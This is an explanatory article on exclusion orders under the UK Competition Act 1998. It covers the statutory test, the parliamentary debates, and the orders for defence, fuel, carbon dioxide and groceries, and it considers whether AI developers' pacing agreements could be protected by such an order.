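# Public policy exclusion orders under the UK Competition Act and coordination between AI companies

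## The ban on anti-competitive agreements and the power to lift it

UK competition law rests mainly on two bans in the *Competition Act 1998* (1998). The Chapter I prohibition covers agreements between businesses that restrict competition, and the Chapter II prohibition covers abuse of a dominant market position. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both, alongside some industry regulators. Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the Act lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, lift either ban for chosen agreements or conduct when there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". An order under this power is called an exclusion order.

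Ministers have made exclusion orders for defence work, fuel, groceries, dairy, health services, ferries and football broadcasting. Coordination between AI companies became a possible subject for another order in September 2026, when several frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) called for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive asked for an antitrust waiver in the United States, meaning official permission for conduct that American competition law might otherwise forbid. The closest equivalent in British law is an exclusion order under paragraph 7.

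### What the Chapter I prohibition covers

The ban applies to "undertakings", which in competition law means any person or body carrying on a business, whatever its legal form. A non-profit that sells a product is therefore an undertaking, just as a listed company is.

Section 2 of the Competition Act 1998 bans agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings (such as a trade body's rule) and concerted practices. A concerted practice is cooperation that stops short of an agreement. Two rivals who tell each other their launch dates and then plan around them may have engaged in one, even if neither promised the other anything.

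Coordination of any of these kinds is unlawful if its "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition within the United Kingdom. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or share out customers, do harm so reliably that the CMA need only establish what the parties agreed and in what setting. Lawyers call these restrictions by object. For other agreements, the CMA has to show a restriction by effect, by comparing the market with how it would have been without the agreement.

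Section 2 also lists examples, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". Some AI companies have in mind pacing agreements, in which developers would jointly delay or limit the training or release of more capable models. Such agreements would on their face limit technical development.

The parties' reasons for agreeing are irrelevant to this test. For example, Ireland's beef processors had more capacity than they could use, so they drew up a scheme in which the firms that stayed in the business would pay others to leave it. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the scheme restricted competition by object. The processors' wish to rescue an industry in crisis did not matter at that stage, and could count only later, when they tried to justify the scheme by its economic benefits.

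That was a ruling on European law, but Parliament modelled the British ban on the European one. Lord Simon of Highbury, who handled the bill for the government in the House of Lords, told peers in February 1998 that European judges had interpreted the treaty's ban broadly and that their interpretation would carry over into domestic law (Hansard, 1998). British courts still start from European case law that predates the end of 2020, though they may now depart from it. So rivals who agree to hold back a product because they sincerely think it dangerous can break the law, just as they can if they do it to keep prices up. Their motive might affect the penalty, but it does not make the agreement lawful.

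An agreement that breaks the ban is void, so neither side can enforce it, and the CMA can fine the businesses involved. Since 1 January 2025 the ban has also covered agreements that nobody carries out in the United Kingdom, if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade" there. A deal signed in San Francisco about models that British businesses pay for could well qualify.

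The Chapter II prohibition, in section 18, can apply without an agreement. It covers conduct "on the part of one or more undertakings" that amounts to abuse of a dominant position and may affect trade within the United Kingdom. One of the examples in section 18 also concerns holding back technology: "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers".

### Paragraph 7, clause by clause

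In the text that Parliament passed in 1998, paragraph 7 has five sub-paragraphs, three on the Chapter I prohibition and two on the Chapter II prohibition.

The main power is in sub-paragraph (1) of the *Competition Act 1998* schedule. The Secretary of State may exclude "a particular agreement" or "any agreement of a particular description" from the Chapter I prohibition if "satisfied" that there are exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy for doing so. A minister could therefore name a single contract between named companies or describe a type of cooperation. Any business whose agreement fitted the description would be protected without having to apply. The coronavirus orders used descriptions, listing the permitted forms of cooperation as "qualifying activities".

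The only legal condition in paragraph 7 is that the minister be satisfied about the reasons. The minister makes that judgement first, and a court can review it. Paragraph 7 does not require the minister to consult the CMA or customers who might lose out, or to set an end date. Nor does the minister have to show that the agreement benefits consumers or that it restricts competition no more than necessary.

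Sub-paragraph (2) allows the order to exclude agreements "only in specified circumstances", which the order itself sets out. A minister can therefore tie an exclusion to a shortage or an epidemic, so that a conversation between two suppliers that is lawful during the emergency would be unlawful once it ends.

It is less clear how much control a minister can keep over when an exclusion applies. A 2020 order for the dairy industry let the Secretary of State end the exclusion early by publishing a notice. The business department defended this as a small administrative discretion that Parliament must have meant to leave to the minister. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, a group of MPs and peers that checks the technical quality of such orders, disagreed. Its *Thirteenth Report of Session 2019–21* (2020) states that "turning legislation on and off is a legislative function", and that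 a minister needs express words, or very nearly that, to do it by administrative notice. The committee reported the clause as one that the Act might not authorise.

The committee's view does not bind a court, and the department had a precedent in a 2012 fuel order that depended on a similar decision by the Secretary of State. But the objection would apply at least as strongly to an order that let a minister or a panel of experts declare later that protection had begun or ended. It would be safer to set out in the order itself what triggers the start and end of protection.

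Under sub-paragraph (3), the order may provide that the Chapter I prohibition "is to be deemed never to have applied" to the agreements it covers. Businesses in a crisis tend to start cooperating before the legal drafting is finished, and an agreement that breaks the ban is void from the beginning. A retrospective clause makes that early cooperation lawful too. Retrospective laws usually draw suspicion, and the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks for retrospective effect that the parent Act does not expressly authorise. The Competition Act does expressly authorise it here. But the clause is optional, and if the minister leaves it out, companies that acted early have no protection for that period.

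Sub-paragraphs (4) and (5) allow the minister to lift the Chapter II prohibition "in particular circumstances", again with retrospective effect if the order so provides. The minister must be satisfied separately that there are exceptional and compelling reasons for doing so. An order that lifts the Chapter I prohibition therefore leaves Chapter II fully in force unless the minister takes this extra step. *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) cites only the powers in sub-paragraphs (1) to (3) at its head, so the minister did not take that step in March 2020.

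In the February 1998 debate, Lord Simon said that the Chapter I and Chapter II bans would work "hand in hand" and that an exemption from Chapter I "cannot provide a blank cheque" for future anti-competitive behaviour (Hansard). He was talking about exemptions that the competition authority then granted case by case, and it had to consider Chapter II before granting one. The text of paragraph 7 places no such duty on a minister making an exclusion order. Large companies relying on an order would have to consider Chapter II themselves.

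### What "exceptional and compelling" means

The Act does not define the phrase, and European law offers little help because the treaty had no equivalent of paragraph 7. The best evidence of what ministers had in mind is a short exchange in the House of Commons on the night of 8 July 1998.

Andrew Lansley, a Conservative, had proposed an amendment to delete the paragraph. John Redwood, who led for the opposition, called the paragraph one of the bill's "large loopholes" and said ministers owed the House an account of how often they would use the power. Ministers had said in committee that they had no intention of using it, and Hansard records that Lansley therefore called it "a catch-all, or perhaps I should say a catch-nothing". He asked why they wanted the power if they did not intend to use it, and when they would use it if they did.

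Lansley also recalled a recent debate on the Human Rights Bill about when ministers should be able to amend an Act by order. Some MPs had argued for "compelling" reasons and others for "exceptional" ones. He had told the Home Secretary that ministers at the trade department used both words together and regarded the combination as the proper high test. This suggests that a reason must be both compelling and exceptional. A strong but commonplace reason, such as lower costs for an industry, would fail, as would an unusual reason of little weight.

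Nigel Griffiths, the junior trade minister, replied for the government that the power "could be exercised only in rare circumstances", according to Hansard. Because the test was "a high hurdle to surmount", he described it as a "reserve" power, which the government had "no present plans" to use. He gave no example of a reason that would meet the test. He called the power a necessary safeguard and pointed out that the previous Conservative government had included it in its draft bill of August 1996.

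The one example of how the power might be used came from the opposition. Redwood mainly wanted to delete a different exclusion, for services of general economic interest, and the government objected that this would endanger the single nationwide price for posting a letter. Redwood replied that ministers could protect the postal tariff with the public policy power instead. A uniform stamp price is a long-standing social policy rather than a response to an emergency, so at least one leading critic of the power thought it reached well beyond crises. The opposition did not press Lansley's amendment to a vote. MPs voted only on the other exclusion, which they kept by 291 votes to 117.

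None of this amounts to a definition. Since *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, courts have been willing to consider a minister's statements in Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, but only if the statement is clear on the point, and "a high hurdle" mostly restates the problem. The phrase weighs against routine use of the power, but it doesn't settle whether the reason must be an emergency or whether a danger that has not yet arrived can be compelling.

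By 2020 the government's emphasis had moved. Defending the dairy order, the business department told the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments that paragraph 7 was an "emergency reserve power" which Parliament would have intended courts to interpret broadly. Strictly, this is compatible with what Griffiths said, because the test for using the power can be demanding and still leave the minister wide discretion once it is met. But the department added the word "emergency", which appears in neither paragraph 7 nor Griffiths's answer.

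Ministers have also used the power more often than MPs might have expected in 1998. The official annotations to the *Competition Act 1998* list nine exclusion orders made between 2012 and 2021, six of them in 2020.

### How a minister makes an order

Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "Secretary of State" in a statute means any one of the Crown's principal secretaries of state, so the power does not legally belong to a particular department. In practice, the business department, under its various names, has handled competition policy, and AI companies would probably have to make their case there first.

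An exclusion order is a statutory instrument, a form of law that a minister makes under powers in an Act. It follows the negative procedure, in which the minister signs the order and lays a copy before both Houses, and the order then stands unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days. The 40 days exclude any period when both Houses are away for more than a few days. Neither House can amend the text.

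This lets the Secretary of State change the law very quickly. The Secretary of State signed the March 2020 groceries order at 1 p.m. and laid it before Parliament at 2.30 p.m., and it came into force the next day. Even an order made more slowly can take effect well before Parliament's time to object runs out. UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) shows that a later order was signed on 17 December 2020 and that the procedure ended on 22 February 2021. The order had been in force for six weeks by then.

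A member who wants to stop an order tables a motion known as a prayer. William Hague, then leader of the opposition, moved in *Monopolies And Mergers (S.i., 1998, No. 2253)* (Hague, 1998) "that an humble Address be presented to Her Majesty", praying that a different competition order be annulled. Six MPs signed the motion. Such motions rarely succeed, because the government controls most of the time for debate in the Commons. The Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979. A successful prayer would end the order only from that day on and would not undo what people had already done under it.

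Committees provide most of the scrutiny. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks legality and drafting, while a separate Lords committee considers policy. Neither can block an order. Several exclusion orders have had faults. In February 2021 the joint committee reported the later groceries order for failing to comply with proper legislative practice, according to UK Parliament. In September 2020 the government made a further order to deal with defects in four of its coronavirus exclusions, according to the catalogue entry for TSO's *The Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order* (2020). A drafting error can matter a good deal to a company relying on an exclusion, because the ban applies to any cooperation outside the order's wording.

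### Other ways out of the ban

Businesses can also defend an agreement on its economic merits. Under section 9 of the *Competition Act 1998*, an agreement is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the agreement must not make it possible for the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. The parties must prove that the conditions are met. Until 1 May 2004, they could notify an agreement to the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, and ask for an individual exemption in advance. Companies now make their own assessment and may learn years later that they were wrong. An exclusion order gives them an answer beforehand, and it can also be based on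 reasons, such as national security, that are hard to express as a benefit to consumers of a product.

A block exemption applies the section 9 exemption to a whole category of agreements. The CMA must first conclude that agreements in the category are likely to meet the four conditions, publish its proposal and consider the responses. It then makes a recommendation, which the Secretary of State may turn into an order, with or without changes. Past categories include research and development agreements and technology transfer. The important difference from paragraph 7 is that a minister who wants a block exemption has to wait for the CMA to recommend it, and the CMA has to think the agreements are good for the economy on balance.

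Section 3 of the Act lets the Secretary of State add exclusions to Schedule 3 by order without exceptional and compelling reasons, but only for agreements that do not in general harm competition, or that are in general best considered under the Chapter II prohibition or the Enterprise Act 2002, which covers mergers and market investigations. An agreement among the leading firms in a market to slow down together is hard to fit into either category. Nor can a minister use section 3 to loosen the public policy test in paragraph 7, because the section permits changes only to certain other paragraphs and to exclusions that ministers have added. Changing the test would take an Act of Parliament. The most recent changes to the wording of section 3 took effect in January 2025, and in August 2026 the section still referred to the order-making powers in Schedule 3.

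Two more exclusions appear alongside paragraph 7 in the *Competition Act 1998* schedule. Paragraph 5 protects agreements and conduct to the extent that businesses engage in them "in order to comply with a legal requirement". It applies without an order, but the law must actually require the conduct. In November 1997 Lord Ezra proposed an amendment under which courts would have presumed that a utility obeying its licence was not abusing its position. Lord Simon rejected it, explaining in Hansard (1997) that doing what a licence requires was protected, but that a wider presumption would give companies "false comfort" because licence conditions do not deal with every competition problem. By the same logic, AI developers would be protected if a statute ordered them to pause, but not if a minister only encouraged them to cooperate. Paragraph 6 lets the Secretary of State exclude agreements by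 order to avoid a conflict with an international obligation of the United Kingdom. The test is much lower than in paragraph 7, since the minister need only think the exclusion "appropriate", but the power can be used only if the country has an obligation that the ban would conflict with.

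## Orders for defence work, fuel and carbon dioxide

Ministers first used the public policy power in 2006, nearly eight years after Nigel Griffiths had described it to MPs as a reserve power. Between 2006 and the pandemic they made four exclusion orders, three for defence work and one for fuel. The defence orders are standing exclusions, which took effect on a set date and contained no end date. The fuel order is a dormant exclusion. It has been law since 2012, but fuel companies can cooperate under it only once a minister has decided that supplies are disrupted or under threat. In autumn 2021 the government activated the fuel exclusion and, within weeks, had to write a new order for carbon dioxide because it had no dormant one to activate.

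### Warships, guided weapons and submarines

*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2006* came into force on 3 April 2006 and is only a few lines long. It excludes agreements on the maintenance and repair of the Royal Navy's surface warships: aircraft carriers, amphibious ships, destroyers, frigates and mine warfare vessels. An agreement qualifies only if its purpose is to let the parties provide or receive that work and it does not restrict competition in any other market. The order names no companies, and a shipyard can rely on it without getting a minister's approval or telling anyone.

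The government worried that there was too little repair work to keep its dockyards going. The competition authority's decision on Babcock's purchase of the Devonport dockyard business, *Completed acquisition by Babcock International Group plc*, refers to a need for immediate measures to distribute the warship support workload "in order to sustain key industrial capabilities". If yards bid against each other for a shrinking amount of work, the losers may close, and the Navy may later need them. Babcock was one of the companies that stood to gain, because its marine division repaired surface ships.

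The next order, *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* (2007), covers "complex weapons", meaning weapons, other than torpedoes, that rely on guidance systems for precision. It also covers their supporting technology, including guidance algorithms, mission software, warheads and stealth. This time the minister controlled who benefited, because the exclusion protected Team CW, a group made up of the Secretary of State and any company that had the relevant skills and a contract with the Secretary of State naming it as a member. The agreement or conduct had to be meant both to protect the country's essential security interests and to maintain or develop the skills needed for these weapons. Any restriction of competition had to stay within the market for complex weapons and their supporting technology.

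The 2007 order lifted the Chapter II prohibition as well as Chapter I. The order gives no reason, but its wording suggests that the government wanted to protect what companies did alone as well as their agreements. The exclusion extended to "any conduct by a member of Team CW", which includes refusing to sell a vital component to a rival. If the order had lifted only Chapter I, a dominant company could still have faced a complaint about such a refusal. Team members were quite likely to be dominant, because the ministry was choosing companies with rare skills to preserve those skills. With both prohibitions lifted, a missile maker outside the team would have had no case under the Act, as long as the member's conduct met the order's conditions.

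*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011* (2011) ended this exclusion on 30 December 2011, after nearly four and a half years. The government's explanatory note gives no reason for that either.

The submarine order is much better documented. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* (2008) came into force on 1 September 2008 and lifts only the Chapter I prohibition. Like the weapons order, it names no companies and relies on the Secretary of State to designate participants by contract. But the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* (2008), which has a Ministry of Defence impact assessment attached, identifies the intended participants as the submarine divisions of BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Babcock Marine.

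BAE Systems designed and built the submarines at Barrow-in-Furness, Rolls-Royce designed the reactors in Derby, and Babcock maintained and refuelled the boats at Devonport. Each was in effect a monopolist with a single customer, the Ministry of Defence, which spent about £900 million a year with the three companies. The fleet had shrunk from 21 submarines in 1990 to 12 by 2008, but the costs of the yards and nuclear facilities had not fallen in proportion. The new Astute class would also need less work at Devonport, because its reactor core lasts the submarine's whole life.

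The ministry considered three ways to cut the overhead. Its 2005 Defence Industrial Strategy had favoured a single company for the whole life of the submarine fleet, but the ministry decided that the three suppliers were too different, and too attached to their own positions, to combine. It kept a second option, improving its separate contract with each supplier, as a fallback. It preferred the third, a collaboration in which the companies would pool facilities, buy parts together and share their internal costs, plans and strategies with each other. The ministry estimated that this would save between £32 million and £132 million a year, or 4 to 15 per cent of its spending with them. It expected the arrangement to cost £7 million to set up over three years and about £1 million a year to run. These early figures left out redundancy costs and the share of the savings that the companies would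 keep.

Saving money would be a weak basis for an exclusion order, but the ministry tied the savings to national security. It argued that without them it would have to cut the planned submarine programme, and that the country would then probably lose the skills to design, build and support the nuclear submarines on which its deterrent depends. The ministry added that national security had counted as an exceptional and compelling reason for the 2006 and 2007 orders, and that the Enterprise Act 2002 lists it among the grounds on which ministers may intervene in mergers. The government made the earlier orders itself, so they are evidence of what ministers will accept rather than of what a court would. The argument shows that a minister can find a reason "compelling" even when the harm is years away and depends on a forecast.

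The ministry wrote that it needed an order because the collaboration "would prevent, restrict or distort competition", and that potential competition between the three companies would disappear in some areas. It considered this a small loss because the companies did different jobs and rarely competed. In its view, the competition that did exist mainly encouraged them to keep duplicate facilities.

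In a 12-week consultation in early 2008, other firms in the industry worried about competition and innovation further down the supply chain, about effects on related markets such as surface ships, and about how the ministry would police the exchange of commercially sensitive information. Some also questioned the proposed scope and the choice of companies for the top tier. The government responded by narrowing the order to work that only the top three suppliers did, such as integrating a submarine's systems. The order leaves out the supply of equipment, where competition was healthy. It also leaves out weapons and the scrapping of old submarines, apart from the removal of the reactor, its fuel and other radioactive material. The government promised to deal with the remaining concerns in its contracts with the companies. For example, the ministry said that only the parts of each company that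 worked on submarines would receive the shared information.

The ministry also discussed with the Office of Fair Trading whether to lift the Chapter II prohibition, as the 2007 order had done. It chose to leave the prohibition in force, and the government judged that the three monopolists could collaborate closely without lifting both prohibitions. The companies planned to buy jointly, which would give them a great deal of power over their suppliers. Chapter II would continue to protect those suppliers from unfair terms, and the ministry said that the companies did not intend to impose any.

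In 2008 the European ban on anti-competitive agreements still applied in the United Kingdom, and a British minister could not lift it. But the European treaty let member states take measures to protect their "essential security interests" connected with arms production, and the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform relied on that exception. This is probably why the weapons and submarine orders both require, in almost the same words, that agreements serve those interests.

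None of the three defence orders contains an end date. This suits an industry in which a submarine takes years to build and serves for 25 years. Companies are unlikely to close a duplicate facility if their permission to share the remaining one might lapse the following year. The risk is that an exclusion outlasts the reasons for it. The Ministry of Defence promised a formal review of the submarine exclusion after three years, with an independent assessment, and a yearly review of the companies' collaboration agreement. These promises are in the impact assessment but not in the order, so the exclusion would continue even if nobody did the reviews. The weapons exclusion ended only because a minister revoked it.

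### The dormant fuel exclusion

The fuel order developed from an earlier plan that relied on a different part of the Act. In September 2000 protesters blockaded refineries and fuel depots, and filling stations ran dry within days. The government then drew up a memorandum of understanding with the oil companies, hauliers, police and trade unions, under which the companies would jointly manage deliveries in a future emergency and give priority to essential users such as the emergency services and food suppliers. Seven oil companies with a combined share of about 95 per cent of British refining capacity asked the Office of Fair Trading whether this was lawful.

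The Office of Fair Trading found in *Memorandum of Understanding on the supply of oil fuels in an emergency* (2001) that the memorandum restricted competition by both object and effect. Jointly arranging to send fuel to chosen customers was a way of controlling and sharing markets, even though the companies had good intentions and the government had drafted and signed the agreement. The Office still found that the plan met the four conditions for a section 9 exemption. In a severe shortage, an open market would deliver fuel to the highest bidders, who might not include emergency services such as ambulances. The Office granted an individual exemption for ten years from 29 September 2000.

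Smaller fuel companies had objected strongly. One of the largest independent suppliers feared "a platform for the legal destruction of independent retailers". The big oil companies refined, wholesaled and retailed fuel, so in a shortage they could keep their own filling stations supplied and withhold fuel from their competitors. The independents' trade association wanted information about stock levels and tanker deliveries kept from rival companies. Another respondent pointed out that the plan could start without a formal state of emergency, which might give the companies cover for actions meant to damage competitors.

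The Office accepted that the information was very sensitive, because companies could use it to target each other's customers, but it concluded that nobody could distribute fuel efficiently in an emergency without it. It therefore attached conditions. Companies could use the information only to deal with the emergency. Where practicable, each essential user had to get fuel from its normal supplier, which gave the independents some protection. The companies also had to tell the Office whenever the plan came into operation and give it access to their planning meetings and documents. The independents' association also wanted the oil companies to share out any surplus fuel according to the previous year's pattern of sales, but the Office did not address the surplus because the memorandum did not cover it.

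The exemption was due to run out in September 2010. By then the Office could no longer grant individual exemptions, and in March 2012 the government gave the companies an exclusion order instead.

*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* (2012) protects a "qualifying protocol", an agreement between the Secretary of State and one or more other parties about distributing fuel during a supply disruption. The protocol must provide that only the Secretary of State can activate it, and that it stays active only while the disruption lasts. The trigger is fairly easy to meet because "fuel supply disruption" includes a threat of significant disruption as well as an actual one.

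The Chapter I prohibition never applies to the protocol itself, so the companies can sign up to a plan before a disruption. The order protects their further agreements only if they make them to carry out the protocol while it is active, and restrict competition only in the fuel markets that the disruption affects. A discussion in a normal month about how to divide up deliveries would seem to fall outside the order's protection, unless it was part of drawing up the protocol. Chapter II still applies throughout, which gives the independents some protection against a refinery that cuts them off.

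Only the protocol sets out what the companies may tell each other or agree, and the order does not require the government to publish it. The 2001 decision gives some idea of the protocol's likely contents, since the earlier plan involved sharing information about supplies at terminals, tanker movements and the number of filling stations open. The order also omits the conditions that the Office imposed in 2001. The protocol may contain something similar, but the 2012 order does not give the competition authority the right to attend the companies' meetings, or even to know that the exclusion is active.

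The government activated the exclusion in September 2021. There were too few lorry drivers to deliver fuel on time, and newspapers published a leaked warning about delays from BP's head of UK retail to officials. Motorists rushed to fill their tanks. Forecourt Trader's *Fuel shortages* describes long queues, filling stations that had run dry after two days of panic buying, and retailers that limited customers to £30 of fuel at a time.

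The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, met fuel executives on Sunday 26 September. That evening he agreed to exempt the industry from the Competition Act "for the purpose of sharing information and optimising supply", in the words of a government statement that Caithness Business reproduced. The measure was called the Downstream Oil Protocol. The next day he told business groups that it would help companies send fuel first to the areas that most needed it, according to the UK Government's *Statement following meeting between the Business Secretary and leading business representative organisations* (2021).

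The country had enough fuel, but it was in the wrong places. *UK Suspends Competition Law to Ease Fuel Crisis* (Perez, 2021) quotes Kwarteng as saying that there had always been "plenty of fuel at refineries and terminals". A company that could see only its own tankers and filling stations would struggle to work out where to send it, which makes this a strong case for sharing information between competitors. It is harder to tell how much the sharing helped, because the government was also offering short-term visas to 5,000 lorry drivers (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2021), and panic buying tends to stop once people's tanks are full.

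The activation needed no new legislation, which is the main attraction of the dormant design. The government had drafted the order nine years earlier, Parliament had already had its chance to object, and the companies could start talking almost at once.

The design also left outsiders rather confused about what had happened. The law firm Beale & Co wrote that the protocol's legal basis was "not so clear". The firm discussed the Energy Act 1976, which had once let ministers suspend an older competition statute for fuel, and noted that exempting an industry from the 1998 Act would take a statutory instrument. Other firms found the 2012 order, but their accounts of the protocol differ. K&L Gates' *Disapplying Competition Law* (2021) states that the government introduced the protocol to combat the crisis. Simmons & Simmons' *Panic at the pumps* (2021) reports Kwarteng's assurance that the order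 was part of a long-standing contingency plan. If competition lawyers cannot easily find the order that lifts the ban, a small fuel distributor is unlikely to be able to check whether its larger rivals are keeping to the order's terms.

Simmons & Simmons also worried more broadly that ministers were increasingly relying on exclusion orders. The firm argued that suspending the law suits short emergencies, and that Parliament should amend the law if it wants companies to cooperate on a long-term problem such as climate change. It reported that a member of the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for such cases, had called it ironic to suspend competition law to keep fossil fuels flowing when nobody would update it to help companies use less of them. At the time, the CMA was consulting on how competition law could better support environmental goals, but the consultation did not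 change the law.

The fuel order also raises a constitutional question, though it may be less open than the dairy order to the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' objection about turning legislation on and off. As the fuel order is worded, the minister's decision activates an agreement between the government and the companies, and the order only describes which agreements qualify. A court might see little substance in this distinction, since in practice the minister still decides when competitors may cooperate.

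### Carbon dioxide in 2021

In the same month the government also faced a shortage of carbon dioxide, for which it had no order ready. Natural gas prices had risen so far that CF Fertilisers, the main British supplier of commercial carbon dioxide, stopped production. Food processors, hospitals and the nuclear industry use carbon dioxide. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2021), the government agreed on 21 September to cover the company's losses from making carbon dioxide for three weeks, up to a limit. The government told CF Fertilisers and the three distributors the company supplied, Air Liquide, BOC and Nippon Gases, to use the time to find a solution that did not need public money.

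That meant agreeing a price at which CF Fertilisers could afford to keep going, so the four companies would have to discuss costs, prices, volumes, customers and the length of contracts. Competing buyers who compare what they will pay a shared supplier clearly risk breaking the Chapter I prohibition. The companies held the talks between 30 September and 12 October with the government's knowledge and agreement, but the minister did not sign the exclusion order until 20 October, and it came into force on 15 November.

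For more than six weeks, the companies relied on the government's stated intention to make an order, which it announced on 1 October and repeated on 11 October. If it had changed its mind, there would have been a record of price talks between competitors and no exclusion to cover them. The retrospective clause in *The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* (2021) removed this risk by covering agreements from those 13 days. The fuel companies had been much safer, because their exclusion was already law when they began to share information.

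The carbon dioxide order is far more specific than the fuel order. It names the companies and treats two kinds of cooperation differently:

| | Price talks | Managing shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | CF Fertilisers and the three distributors | The three distributors only |
| What they could share | Purchase prices, quantities, contract lengths and customers' names | Stock levels and shortages, and plans for allocating and moving the gas, but no costs or prices |
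| Period covered | 30 September to 12 October 2021 | 30 September 2021 to 31 January 2022 |

The distributors could therefore compare the prices they paid for the gas only during the negotiations. Any resulting purchase contract had to end by 31 January 2022, when the order expired, so that the companies would go back to negotiating separately. In case supplies failed again, the provisions on shortages let the distributors work together to direct the gas to essential users, such as those who needed it for health care, food or animal welfare.

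To qualify for protection, the companies also had to send the Secretary of State the names of the parties, a description of the agreement and its date within 14 days. For agreements made before the order came into force, the 14 days ran from 15 November. The Secretary of State had to publish a register of these agreements, so customers and competitors could at least learn that they existed. The 2012 fuel order contains no such requirement.

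The government consulted the companies involved but held no public consultation, and it prepared no impact assessment because the order would last less than a year. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy acknowledged a longer-term risk that firms would learn how their competitors operate. Any temporary exclusion carries this risk, because companies cannot forget what they have learned about each other's customers and contract terms when the order expires. The department argued that a shortage, which could have affected critical national infrastructure, would do much more harm.

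Parliament's scrutiny of the order came late and had no effect. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee summarised the order in November without drawing it to the special attention of the House, and the period for objections ended on 29 November. The UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* (2021) records that the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments reported the order as defectively drafted on 12 January 2022. This was three months after the price talks had finished and less than three weeks before the order expired.

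## The groceries orders of 2020

In March 2020 ministers lifted the Chapter I prohibition so that supermarkets could work together during the coronavirus pandemic. This groceries order, which lasted until October, introduced the 14-day notification rule and public register later used in the carbon dioxide order. Ministers made another groceries order in December, partly because they feared that food supplies would suffer when the Brexit transition period ended.

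### From request to order

In March 2020 shoppers were emptying the shelves, and supermarkets wanted to plan their response together. According to Taylor Wessing's *COVID-19* (2020), they again asked for looser competition rules so that they could cooperate on deliveries to remote areas and keep food available if the pandemic forced shops to close. Other law firms described the request more cautiously. Bristows' *COVID-19* (2020) refers to supermarkets calling for clarity about whether they could cooperate, and RPC's *COVID-19* (2020) to a search for "adequate comfort" that they would not face enforcement action. These accounts suggest that the companies mainly wanted certainty, and that some of what they planned may already have been lawful.

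On 19 March the environment secretary, George Eustice, told supermarket chief executives that the government would temporarily relax competition law. The government's press release, *Supermarkets to join forces to feed the nation*, said that retailers would be able to compare stock levels, pool staff, and share depots and delivery vans. The British Retail Consortium, the industry's trade association, added that retailers could agree common product specifications, which would help producers make more food.

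The announcement did not change the law, so until the order came into force nine days later, supermarkets that cooperated were relying on the government's promise and a statement from the CMA. In *COVID-19* (2020), published on the day of the announcement, the CMA wrote that it had "no intention" of acting against cooperation or rationing that was necessary to protect consumers.

Paul Scully, a junior business minister, signed the order on 27 March, and it took effect the next day. By convention, ministers leave at least 21 days between laying an order before Parliament and bringing it into force. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020) acknowledges the breach and attributes it to unprecedented demand. The department held no formal consultation. It also prepared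 no full impact assessment, for the same reason it later gave for the carbon dioxide order.

### What the March order allowed

*The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* protected retailers and their suppliers and, separately, the logistics firms that deliver and store goods for them. "Groceries" meant food and drink to take home, non-prescription medicines, pet food, toiletries, and cleaning and household products. It did not include petrol, clothes, toys, tobacco or various other supermarket goods.

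The definition of a supplier included companies anywhere in the world and companies that were only trying to enter the business. A wholesaler whose restaurant customers had closed could therefore take part as soon as it started looking for supermarkets to buy its stock. Defra's *Written evidence submitted by the Department for Food, Environment and Rural Affairs* lists redistributing food meant for the hospitality trade as one of the activities the change allowed.

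Retailers and suppliers could make agreements about eight qualifying activities:

- limiting how much of a product customers could buy;
- sharing staff or premises, or bringing in workers from other industries;
- deciding which products to supply, including simpler ranges and specifications;
- exchanging daily information about stock and shortages;
- exchanging information about the services of logistics firms;
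- helping particular customers, such as critical workers and clinically vulnerable people;
- closing stores temporarily or coordinating their opening hours; and
- supplying parts of the country that were especially vulnerable to shortages.

Logistics firms had a shorter list of five permitted activities. They could share staff or facilities, and exchange information about available workers, storage capacity, warehouse services and delivery vehicles. Each agreement had to be between at least two retailers or suppliers, or between at least two logistics firms. The order therefore did not cover a contract between one supermarket and one haulier, but such a contract would rarely break the ban because the two do not compete with each other.

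Cooperation on either list still had to meet several conditions. The companies could not share information about costs or prices with each other. The purpose of their agreement had to be to prevent or reduce a coronavirus-related disruption to consumers' grocery supply. Any restriction of competition had to result from the qualifying activities and stay within a groceries market that the disruption affected. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy added that companies could not use the exclusion to discuss future business plans.

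The companies also had to write to the Secretary of State within 14 days with their names, the nature and date of the agreement, and the groceries involved. An agreement that met every other condition but went unreported was still subject to the ban. Companies did not need approval and could start cooperating at once. The order required the Secretary of State to keep and publish a register of agreements, but gave no power to reject them.

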